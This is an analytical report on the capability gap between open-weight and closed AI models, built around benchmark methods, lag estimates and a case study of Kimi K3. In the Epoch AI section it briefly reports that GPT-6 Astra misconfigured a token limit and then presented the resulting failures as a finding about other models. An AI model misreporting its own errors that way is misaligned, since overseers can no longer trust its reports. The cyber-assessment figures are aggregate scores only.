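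AA-Briefcase is a better test of whether models can use large amounts of material. Models must produce finished work, such as spreadsheets, from thousands of complicated files. In July 2026 Kimi K3 scored 1,543, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1,574 and more than 700 points above Kimi K2.6. If the scale works like the arena's, Fable's 31-point lead means its work would be preferred to Kimi K3's about 54% of the time. Because all the tasks are private, leaked questions or practice on a well-known public test can't easily explain the result. But Kimi K3 was slow, averaging nearly an hour per task, and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

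### Where open models have led

Kimi K3 also took first place on WebDev Arena, where people compare websites two models built from the same request. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that it was the first open model to do so, with 1,678 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,634. A 44-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons between the two. Voters can judge a page's appearance and try its buttons, but most won't read the code, so the result is better evidence of the finished page's quality than of how easy its code would be to maintain.

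GLM-5.2 led all models on PostTrainBench, a test of long-running coding work, though it had stalled partway through AISI's network. This is an important exception to the pattern on long tasks, so length alone doesn't explain why open models fall behind. They may do well on long jobs of a kind they have practiced and badly on unfamiliar ones, but two tests are too few to establish that.

Both leads date from the summer of 2026, before the release of closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2, so they may not have lasted.

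### Professional work

Tests of professional work combine many of these abilities. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and software engineering. Fourteen specialist companies helped write the tasks. The best model on the day of release, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 12%.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4% by late November. The best model from any company other than OpenAI and Anthropic was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in fifth place with 10.9%. Another Gemini model came sixth with 10.1%, so no open-weight model from outside those three companies could have scored above 10.1%.

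If we treat each task as pass or fail, the gap between 19.3% and 10.1% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 16 points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but GDPx can't yet show whether the best closed model is slightly better than the best open one or several times as good. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Kan and colleagues consider saturated, K3.1 Pro was within a point of Opus 5.5.

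Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have safety filters that sometimes block GDPx tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. This lowers their scores, so their lead in ability is probably larger than their lead on the main leaderboard, though customers don't benefit from that ability when their requests are refused. But Kan and colleagues widened the measured gap by choosing fields in which the strongest models are most valuable and leaving out others, such as government and real estate. They write that many jobs already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. On those jobs, an open model may be just as useful.

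Epoch AI tried to automate its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short reports and planning research, with about as much background as a new employee gets. Each model had one attempt, and staff marked the results against the standards they use for people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

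Mantell and Stewart add that the closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with that. This is more worrying for open models than a low score on open-ended tasks, where all the models did badly. But 11 tasks at one organization are a small sample, and other employers might see a different gap.

A score of 65% was still a failure. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An employee would have had to find the mistake and repeat the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

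Reporting only that every model failed could hide differences in how useful they were. But the percentage doesn't measure the share of a job that a model can take over. Employers care about how much time people spend correcting the result, and one hidden error can take longer to correct than several obvious omissions.

Removing easy tasks can also hide a gap. Hong and colleagues dropped a task that involved making simple charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If the open models were worse at it, the remaining tasks understate the closed model's advantage.

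### What adoption shows

The experience of people who use a model for work may be a better measure of its abilities than a benchmark score. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its scores in early 2025. They say GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but the contrast supports the view that open models have become more useful as well as better at tests.

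They also report that Fireworks, which hosts models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The figures are almost five months apart in a period of rapid growth, and OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT. Tokens are also a poor measure of useful work, because one model may need several times as many as another for the same job, and a company may send millions of simple requests to a cheap model and a few difficult ones to an expensive model.

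Price makes adoption hard to interpret. Understanding AI quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whose company 8090 moved much of its work to Kimi K2 because it performed better on the host they used and was "a ton cheaper" than OpenAI and Anthropic. From the outside, we can't tell whether the company would have switched at equal prices. According to Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, the advantages of open weights include control and privacy, but not necessarily low running costs. A hospital that can't send records to an outside company might choose an open model even if it knew a closed one was better.

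Some people choose a weaker model on purpose. A programmer commenting on the LessWrong study had already paid for access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes used Qwen3.6 27B, a much smaller open model. It needed close supervision, so the programmer had to keep understanding the code. The programmer argued that open models become worth using once they pass a certain level of ability, however far ahead the frontier is.

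Adoption of an open model is good evidence that it does a job well enough for its price, but weak evidence that it matches the frontier. Low adoption is just as ambiguous, since a company may avoid a Chinese model for legal or political reasons. Companies could provide better evidence by running an open and a closed model on the same work, recording how much correction each result needs, and publishing which jobs they moved to the open model and which they later moved back.

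## Expressing the gap in months

A five-point gap can be trivial on one benchmark and serious on another. Converting results into months gives every test the same unit. It is also easier for most readers to understand "about as good as the best closed model of early September" than "337 on the Progress Index". Stating the gap in months also helps with some decisions, such as how quickly software makers must fix weaknesses.

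Converting the gap into months requires several choices, and people make them differently. Published estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months, sometimes for the same model.

### Looking back and looking forward

A backward lag is the age of the closed model that an open model now equals. Raschka measures it from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded the open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days earlier. Using Moonshot's October launch date, when the weights were still private, would make the lag shorter. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release.

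This calculation does not use the current leader's score. Claude Fable 5.2 leads K3.1 Pro by 31 points on the Progress Index, but K3.1 Pro's lag in months would be the same if the lead were 10 points or 100.

A forward lag is the time open models will need to reach today's frontier, and nobody can measure it until they do. If the lag is 64 days, as it was for K3.1 Pro, an open model will in January 2027 match Fable 5.2, which was released in November. If the lag is 175 days, as it was for Ergo, an open model will match it in about May. Both dates assume that Fable 5.2's advance is no harder to copy than earlier ones.

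For older closed models, we can see how long open models took to catch up. Cloutier and colleagues combined four tests of coding, web research and customer service into one score. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 on that score 4.8 months after Opus came out, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

Predicting the forward lag from a trend is risky. In mid-2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the shrinking backward lag on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and the line reached zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin did not take that forecast seriously. Averaged over 18 of the firm's measures, the lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period, so the line's slope depended on which measure Dborin used. Raschka published on December 3 and found K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, though on a different index from the same firm.

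### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Matching an open model to an equally capable closed one requires a way to combine scores from different benchmarks. A plain average works only if every model has scores on the same benchmarks. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once models score near the maximum, so a model from 2024 and one from 2026 may have few in common.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gets around this by estimating the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the model's chance of success is

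*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results.

Models that took both an old and a new test let us compare models that took only one of them. Suppose model A solves 50% of the tasks on an old test and model B solves 73%. On a newer, harder test, B solves 27% and model C solves 50%. If all the tasks within each test are equally difficult, B is one unit above A and C is one unit above B, so C is two units above A.

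CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, as on a chess or arena scale. In May 2026 it put GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

times V4 Pro's. Each score has a 95% margin of 28 points. If those errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

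A 14-fold difference in odds does not mean that GPT-5.5 solves 14 times as many tasks. The effect on the success rate depends on how hard the task is:

| V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 2% | 22% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 98% | 99.9% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of these three kinds of task, V4 Pro would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score 72%. The odds calculated from those scores differ only 2.6-fold, because many of the tasks are too easy or too hard to separate the models. This helps explain why the gaps in CAISI's benchmark results look smaller than 14-fold. GPT-5.5's odds were at most about five times V4 Pro's on every benchmark except a mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

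The formula also assumes that a stronger model is stronger on every task by the same factor. This does not hold for V4 Pro, which beat Claude Opus 4.6 in mathematics but not overall. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally. If it gave mathematics more weight, V4 Pro would match a newer model.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI uses a related method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a framework that places models and benchmarks on one scale without assuming how fast models improve over time or with more computing power. The index uses results from many outside leaderboards and, for some older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, scores that developers reported. Like the second Open LLM Leaderboard, it rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero.

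The index's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at exactly 130 points and GPT-5 at exactly 150. When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's 50% time horizon.

To measure the lag, Epoch AI identified the highest-scoring open-weight model as of each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It then looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than that open model.

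Epoch AI tests significance by repeatedly resampling its benchmark results. Each time, it draws results at random, allowing repeats, until it has a set the same size as the original, and recalculates every model's score. An open model counts as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. By this rule, open models trailed by four months on average. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the earlier leader's, the lag was six months.

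The four-month rule favors open models because a model with few benchmark results has an uncertain score, which makes it easier to count as level with a stronger model. The two estimates are therefore best read together, with the four-month figure as the time since open models were plausibly level with the frontier and the other as the time since they were probably level.

### Following one model through the table

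Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, and scored 151.60 on Epoch AI's index. These closed models had set records in the preceding months:

| Closed model | Released | Score | K2.6's lag at release if this is the first model it had not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.00 | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | 150.21 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.45 | 5.0 months |
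| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 154.19 | 4.3 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 155.89 | 2.4 months |

K2.6's best estimate is between GPT-5 Pro's and Gemini 3 Pro's, so its lag under the stricter rule is five months. But it trails Gemini 3 Pro by less than two points, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap widely. If K2.6 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro in at least 5% of the samples, the generous rule would treat them as level and cut the lag to 4.3 months. If K2.6 also matched GPT-5.2 Pro under that rule, the lag would fall to 2.4 months. The published intervals aren't enough to determine whether K2.6 matches either model, because Epoch AI compares two models within each sample and some errors affect both.

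A difference of two or three points can therefore halve the lag. The stricter figure also kept growing after K2.6's release, although neither K2.6 nor Gemini 3 Pro had changed. If K2.6 was still the leading open model on May 28, its lag had reached 6.3 months.

### Recent estimates

The table also includes a calculation from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses Artificial Analysis data and covers the 23 models that set a new record for open models on the Intelligence Index.

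| Source | Date | Tests | Definition | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report | age of US models similar to V4 Pro | about 2 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | 16 benchmarks, some private | age of US model similar to V4 Pro | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI | daily average, earlier leader not significantly better | 4 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI | daily average, open model's estimate higher | 6 |
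| Dborin | June 2026 | 18 Artificial Analysis measures | monthly look back, averaged over the measures | just under 5 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Intelligence Index 4.1 | first closed model to match, at the open model's release | 3.4 for GLM-5.2 (2.2 to 9.8 since 2023) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | 15 benchmarks, one private | age of US model similar to GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | four agentic benchmarks | time until an open model passed a given closed one | 4.8 and 6 |
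| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index | first closed model to match, as of December 3 | 3.1 for K3.1 Pro, 5.8 for Ergo |

The choice of tests has the largest effect on the estimated gap. Three of these estimates cover V4 Pro and use the same release date. It was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index and eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks. CAISI's benchmarks included private tests, on which open models generally do worse.

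The highest figure in the table, 9.8 months, is for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024. It was level on the Intelligence Index with Claude 3 Opus, which was that much older. On Epoch AI's index, the first closed models to score higher than V3 were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released about three and a half months before it. Cloutier and colleagues found V3 about level with GPT-4o, released seven and a half months before it. The 9.8-month figure is probably the least reliable of the three, because that version of the Intelligence Index uses tests hard enough for the models of 2026. Older models got few of the questions right, and yaroslavvb warns that the order of the weakest models is noisy.

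CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones. Both Chinese models in the table are open-weight, so its figures also describe open models, but the two comparisons can give different results. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. That average includes closed Chinese models and leaves out the American open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, that were among the best open models in 2024.

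The day on which someone measures matters as well. An open leader's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, as K3.1 Pro's did when it went from 64 days to 93 in under a month. An estimate made on release day catches the lag at its lowest. If open leaders always arrived 64 days behind and each held the lead for 60 days, the average lag over the whole period would be

64 + 60/2 = 94 days

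so a release-day figure and a daily average could differ by a month without any disagreement about the models.

### What the estimates leave out

All these estimates date closed models from their release, but developers have them earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, about 114 days passed before Fable 5 came out. Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5 by release date, and 289 days, or nine and a half months, behind when measured from the assumed end of Mythos' training. The longer figure is somewhat unfair to Amazon, which must also have spent time testing Ergo before release. The fairest comparison would use the end of training for both models, but developers rarely publish those dates.

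Some closed models never reach the public, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. This matters little to a buyer, who can't use them, but a great deal to a government that wants to know how far a leading laboratory is ahead of everyone else.

Heavy use of public benchmarks also makes the lag look shorter, as Epoch AI acknowledges about its own index. Missing results can make it look longer. Epoch AI's table lists V4 Pro, released four days after K2.6, but gives it no score. If V4 Pro would have scored higher than K2.6, the lag for the last month of the study was shorter than Epoch AI found. The comparison leaves out models with too few results, and very new models are the most likely to have too few.

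A more basic difficulty is that a month is not a fixed amount of progress. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to rise by eight points, the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026:

8/14 × 12 ≈ 6.9

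If closed developers slowed to 6 points a year, the same difference in ability would equal 16 months instead of seven. The seven-month figure is close to Epoch AI's stricter lag of six months. The two needn't match exactly, because the frontier moves in jumps.

### Whether the lag is growing or shrinking

Epoch AI's figures suggest that the gap has widened slightly. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months and about seven points since January 2023. For early 2026, it found a lag of four months and eight points. But the 90% confidence interval for the eight points runs from 7 to 11, so the increase could be chance. The first average also covers almost three years, while the second covers only five months. In addition, Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new benchmark results come in. Kimi K2 had 134.8 points in the October table and 140.6 in the May table. Because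 one model's score changed by nearly six points, a one-point change in the average gap is hard to interpret.

CAISI's figures seem to show the gap narrowing, from eight months for V4 Pro in May to six for GLM-5.2 in July, but CAISI changed its tests between the two estimates. The July benchmarks no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had lagged far behind. GLM-5.2 probably was an advance, since CAISI considered it the most capable open-weight model at its release. But the two figures would be comparable only if CAISI recalculated one of them with the other's benchmarks.

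Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that the gap is narrowing. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that open models caught up with the first leading closed model of each era in about half the time it took in the previous era. In the reasoning era, which began in September 2024, it took 8.5 months. In the agent era, K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, which is fairly close to half of that, but GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Three eras are a small basis for a trend, and each has its own benchmarks. Matching the first model of an era also doesn't mean matching the frontier, which may have moved on by then. Still, longer safety testing by closed developers probably doesn't explain the shorter catch-up times, since the 218-day delay before GPT-4's release was longer than the delay before Fable 5's.

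Dborin's breakdown suggests why these results conflict. On Artificial Analysis' coding index, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most of the other measures the lag grew moderately. Tests with a lot of programming will therefore show open models catching up quickly, while averages over many subjects will show almost no change. In hacking, AISI found a shorter lag in mid-2026 than in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also says the overall gap narrowed over two years to between four and eight months, but it takes those figures from outside data.

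Raschka's release-day lags show no steady trend either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64. K3.1 Pro's lag is the shortest of the four, but it is only a week shorter than Llama 3.1 405B's in 2024.

The evidence therefore suggests that the gap has narrowed a lot in coding, but the overall lag has changed little, mostly staying between three and eight months. The difference in ability can grow even when the lag in months is steady. A model four months behind the frontier trails by two points if the frontier gains 6 points a year, and by almost five if it gains 14. Open models have thus had to improve much faster just to stay the same number of months behind.

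## Checking one claim from start to finish: Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot made its new model, Kimi K3, available through its apps and API and promised to release the weights by July 27. Within days, American journalists were reporting that China had caught up in AI. K3 is a good example to check because many people tested it quickly and got conflicting results.

### What Moonshot and the press said

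Moonshot wrote on K3's launch page that the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", which it named as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It claimed only that K3 consistently beat the other models it had tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Under "Limitations", it added that K3 was noticeably less pleasant to use than Fable 5 or Sol.

The first press reports were fairly careful. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) said K3 "may rival the best American systems" and warned that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability. A follow-up, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, stated flatly that the lead "is gone" and that K3 had caught up with models that had defined the US frontier "just weeks ago".

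The strong claim is that K3 equaled Fable 5 and Sol, the best public models on the day it launched. The weaker claim is that it equaled Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 49 days earlier.

### The 35 published benchmarks

Moonshot published a table with 35 rows of scores. The analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 30 wins for K3 over Opus 4.8, 19 over Sol and 12 over Fable 5. A recount from Moonshot's table gives the same totals:

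| Category | Rows | Wins over Opus 4.8 | Wins over Sol | Wins over Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Agentic work | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 30 | 19 | 12 |

K3 won 19 rows against Sol, lost 14 and tied one, and one other row has no score for Sol. Against Fable 5, K3 won 12 rows, lost 22 and tied one.

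If K3 and Sol were equally good and each of the 33 decided rows were a coin flip, K3 would win 16.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √33/2, or about 2.9. K3's 19 wins are within one standard deviation of that average, so the count can't show that K3 was better than Sol. Its 30 wins out of 35 against Opus 4.8 are more than four standard deviations above an even split. However, the rows are not fully independent, because five benchmarks appear twice, once with tools and once without.

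A count of wins also doesn't show the margins. Five of K3's 12 wins over Fable 5 were by less than one percentage point, and only three were by more than two points. K3 lost to Fable 5 by more than five points on six rows.

Two of the three larger wins were doubtful. K3 led by 3.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but in the model card that Moonshot published with the weights, Fable 5's score had risen from 84.6% to 88.0%, which cut K3's lead to 0.3 points. K3 also led by seven points on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs. According to the model card, Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of those tasks, meaning that its safety rules blocked a request and the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. Including fallbacks in the score makes sense for customers, who would experience them too, but it understates what Fable 5 can do.

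Moonshot ran K3 at maximum reasoning effort, mostly in its own scaffold, Kimi Code, and took many of the rival models' scores from other sources. The scaffold seems to have mattered little. K3 scored 67.5% on DeepSWE with Kimi Code and 67.3% with the official leaderboard's scaffold. On Moonshot's internal coding benchmark, it did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code (73.7%) than with Kimi Code (72.9%).

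The selection of tests was a bigger problem. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 rows covered vision or agentic work. The table had no tests of hacking, biology or long documents, no demanding mathematics test, and no measure of how many tokens a model needed. Three of the benchmarks were Moonshot's own.

Taken at face value, the table supports the weak claim and contradicts the strong one. Moonshot's description of its own results was accurate.

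### Arena ranks

Axios relied mainly on Arena's rankings. K3 ranked first in front-end coding, the WebDev Arena result described earlier. In the overall text ranking, it tied with Sol and placed above the standard version of Opus 4.8.

The front-end result showed that voters ranked K3 first at one job. The text rank made the weak claim more plausible, but a tie with Sol in everyday chat is little evidence of how K3 handles difficult work. Axios also reported that K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8. That was true of the list price, but K3 cost more to run on AA-Briefcase because it used so many tokens.

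### The first outside scores

Within a day of the launch, Artificial Analysis had ranked K3 third on its Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and Sol. scaling01 used the launch dates of the models just below and above K3 on that index to estimate its lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months.

Epoch AI's first results were less favorable. On FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 used Epoch AI's results and some of Moonshot's to calculate an unofficial score of 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (90% confidence interval: 153.9 to 158.2). That placed K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

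The two indexes thus gave lags that differed by more than three months for the same model in the same week. Scaling01 had first predicted K3's Epoch score from its Intelligence Index score and got 158.3, almost three points too high. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that error equals about two and a half months of progress. K3's strengths were agentic tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Intelligence Index.

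By July 20, other people had tried K3 on their own tests, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, collected the results:

- On a benchmark of debates between models, K3 came second to Fable 5.
- On GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgment in computational biology, K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 refused most of the questions.
- On DeepSec, a private security benchmark, K3 was about level with GPT-5.5 and a tier below Sol.
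- On most of another tester's security benchmarks, K3 did worse than xAI's Grok 4.5.

Users' impressions varied just as much. One put K3 in the top three with Sol and Fable 5. Another gave all three a hard machine learning design problem, and only Sol and Fable 5 gave workable answers. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, judged K3 about equal to the best public models of early 2026 for agentic coding. These were small, informal trials, and Moonshot's servers were so overloaded that some people struggled to get any answer. thezvi concluded that K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier, and probably six.

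Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, wrote that K3 "typically matches or trails" Fable 5 and Sol, but suspected from its brittleness that Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, Moonshot's competitor, and gave no test results to support the suspicion. K3's second place on AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are private, is evidence against such tuning. The FrontierMath result fits the suspicion better, but may just mean K3 was weaker at advanced mathematics.

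These results weakened the strong claim considerably. They also cast doubt on the weak one, since K3 seemed to match Opus 4.8 in some kinds of work but only older models in others.

### The British and American cyber assessment

On July 23, the British and American government testing centers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which used two tests to assess K3's hacking ability. The first, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

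The second test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack that AISI had earlier given to GLM-5.2. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

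The US average of 76% appears in press accounts of the assessment, including *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

The gap in code execution is far too large to be chance. K3 failed all 41 tasks, so its true success rate is probably below about 7%, while the strongest US models succeeded on nearly half. The evidence from complete network attacks is weaker because there were so few attempts. K3 completed one of ten, and the two best closed models completed six and seven. K3's true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

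The assessment doesn't name the strongest US models, so we can't convert the gap into months from it alone, but an earlier AISI test allows a rough estimate. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on the same network and Mythos Preview averaged 22. If the conditions were similar, K3 was about as good as Opus 4.6, which came out in February, or slightly better, since no model had completed the attack before Mythos Preview. That suggests a lag of about five months.

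There are several reasons for caution:

- **Few tests.** Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the two centers ran only a small selection of their tests, and called the results preliminary. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.
- **Safeguards.** The centers switched off the US models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not hide their ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, so customers could not have gotten the same results. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.
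- **Settings.** K3 uses a lot of tokens, so the limit may have cost it some steps. Moonshot also warns that K3 can become very unstable if the scaffold fails to send back all its earlier reasoning.

In its table, Moonshot compared K3 with Fable 5 as customers get it, with safeguards on, which made the gap look smaller. The two governments excluded the effect of safeguards in this assessment and compared the models' underlying ability. That made the gap larger, but it is the right comparison for judging how advanced a country's models are.

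After July 23, the strong claim could not be defended as a general statement. The assessment did not cover K3's rank in web design or office work, but "America's AI lead" also includes the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

### After the weights came out

Moonshot released the weights on July 27, as promised. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, so few people could run the model themselves.

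The model card that came with the weights had 50 rows of scores, counting tests with and without tools separately. Moonshot had dropped one of its own benchmarks, added 16 rows and revised several scores. Some revisions helped K3. Its score on APEX-Agents, a test of professional tasks, rose from 37.6% to 41.0%, which put K3 ahead of Sol and Opus 4.8. On the 34 rows that appear in both tables, K3's wins rose from 29 to 31 against Opus 4.8 and from 19 to 21 against Sol, and stayed at 11 against Fable 5.

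The new rows partly addressed scaling01's complaint about the selection. K3's 74.7% on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, was the best score in the table. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, K3 scored 23.4%, behind Sol (32.3%), Fable 5 (28.6%) and the older GPT-5.5 (27.1%). K3's weakness in hard mathematics therefore seems to extend to physics.

The security company Irregular ran K3's weights on its own servers. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Closed models had first done so in early 2026. K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, where models look for new weaknesses in real software. Irregular thought K3 had enough security knowledge but was less reliable than the best closed models over a long operation.

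Irregular's result supports the government assessment, because Irregular used different tests and did not depend on Moonshot's API. AISI had said it intended to run all the tests it had used for GLM-5.2 on K3 once the weights were public.

The other results described earlier are mixed, with a near-tie on Ruby on Rails' coding tasks but a long lag in visual reasoning. Raschka's overall figure of 95 days is longer than the lag implied by the Intelligence Index in July and shorter than the estimates based on Epoch AI's index.

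### The dispute over distillation

Before K3 launched, Anthropic accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of training their models on millions of exchanges with American models. After the launch, the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to improve K3 and of having access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to US export controls.

K3's behavior offers some support for the charge that it was distilled from Claude. One user found that K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten. Others noticed that its written reasoning followed the same pattern as Claude's. A model could pick up the name from Claude conversations posted online, but the similar reasoning is harder to explain that way.

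Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when K3 came out, which limits how much it could have contributed. That is long enough for some fine-tuning but not for pre-training a model of K3's size. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. Ball, whose employer competes with Moonshot, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. thezvi thought distillation was clearly part of the explanation but far from all of it.

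The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could also explain K3's poor hacking scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of hacking. This is plausible, but other explanations fit the scores equally well. Moonshot might have left hacking material out of the training data. Constantin reports that Moonshot said it did this for K3.1 Pro. Or K3 may simply be worse at long, complicated reasoning, which would also explain its results in mathematics and physics.

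Even if K3 was distilled from Claude, its scores still stand, because a distilled model's abilities are real. But if Moonshot depended heavily on Claude's answers, K3 is weaker evidence that the company could have reached the same level alone, which matters when using K3 to judge China's position.

### K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, on October 23. Maier reports that it scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. It ranked fourth among 215 models on the Intelligence Index. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, notes that it passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that index but was far behind Astra on Amazon's private tasks. Franzen also reports allegations of a scandal over paid influencers, which is a reason to discount enthusiastic posts about the model.

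K3.1 Pro's gains show that K3's base model could support better results than K3 achieved in July, but they don't confirm the July claim. K3.1 Pro is a different model, released three months later, when the best closed models had also improved.

### K3's standing at release

In July, it would have been accurate to say that Kimi K3 was about to become the strongest open-weight model and that it led all public models in front-end web design. On the benchmarks Moonshot chose, K3 at maximum effort beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most, roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol, and trailed Claude Fable 5. On broader measures it was probably three to six months behind the closed frontier, and it was far behind the strongest US models in hacking.

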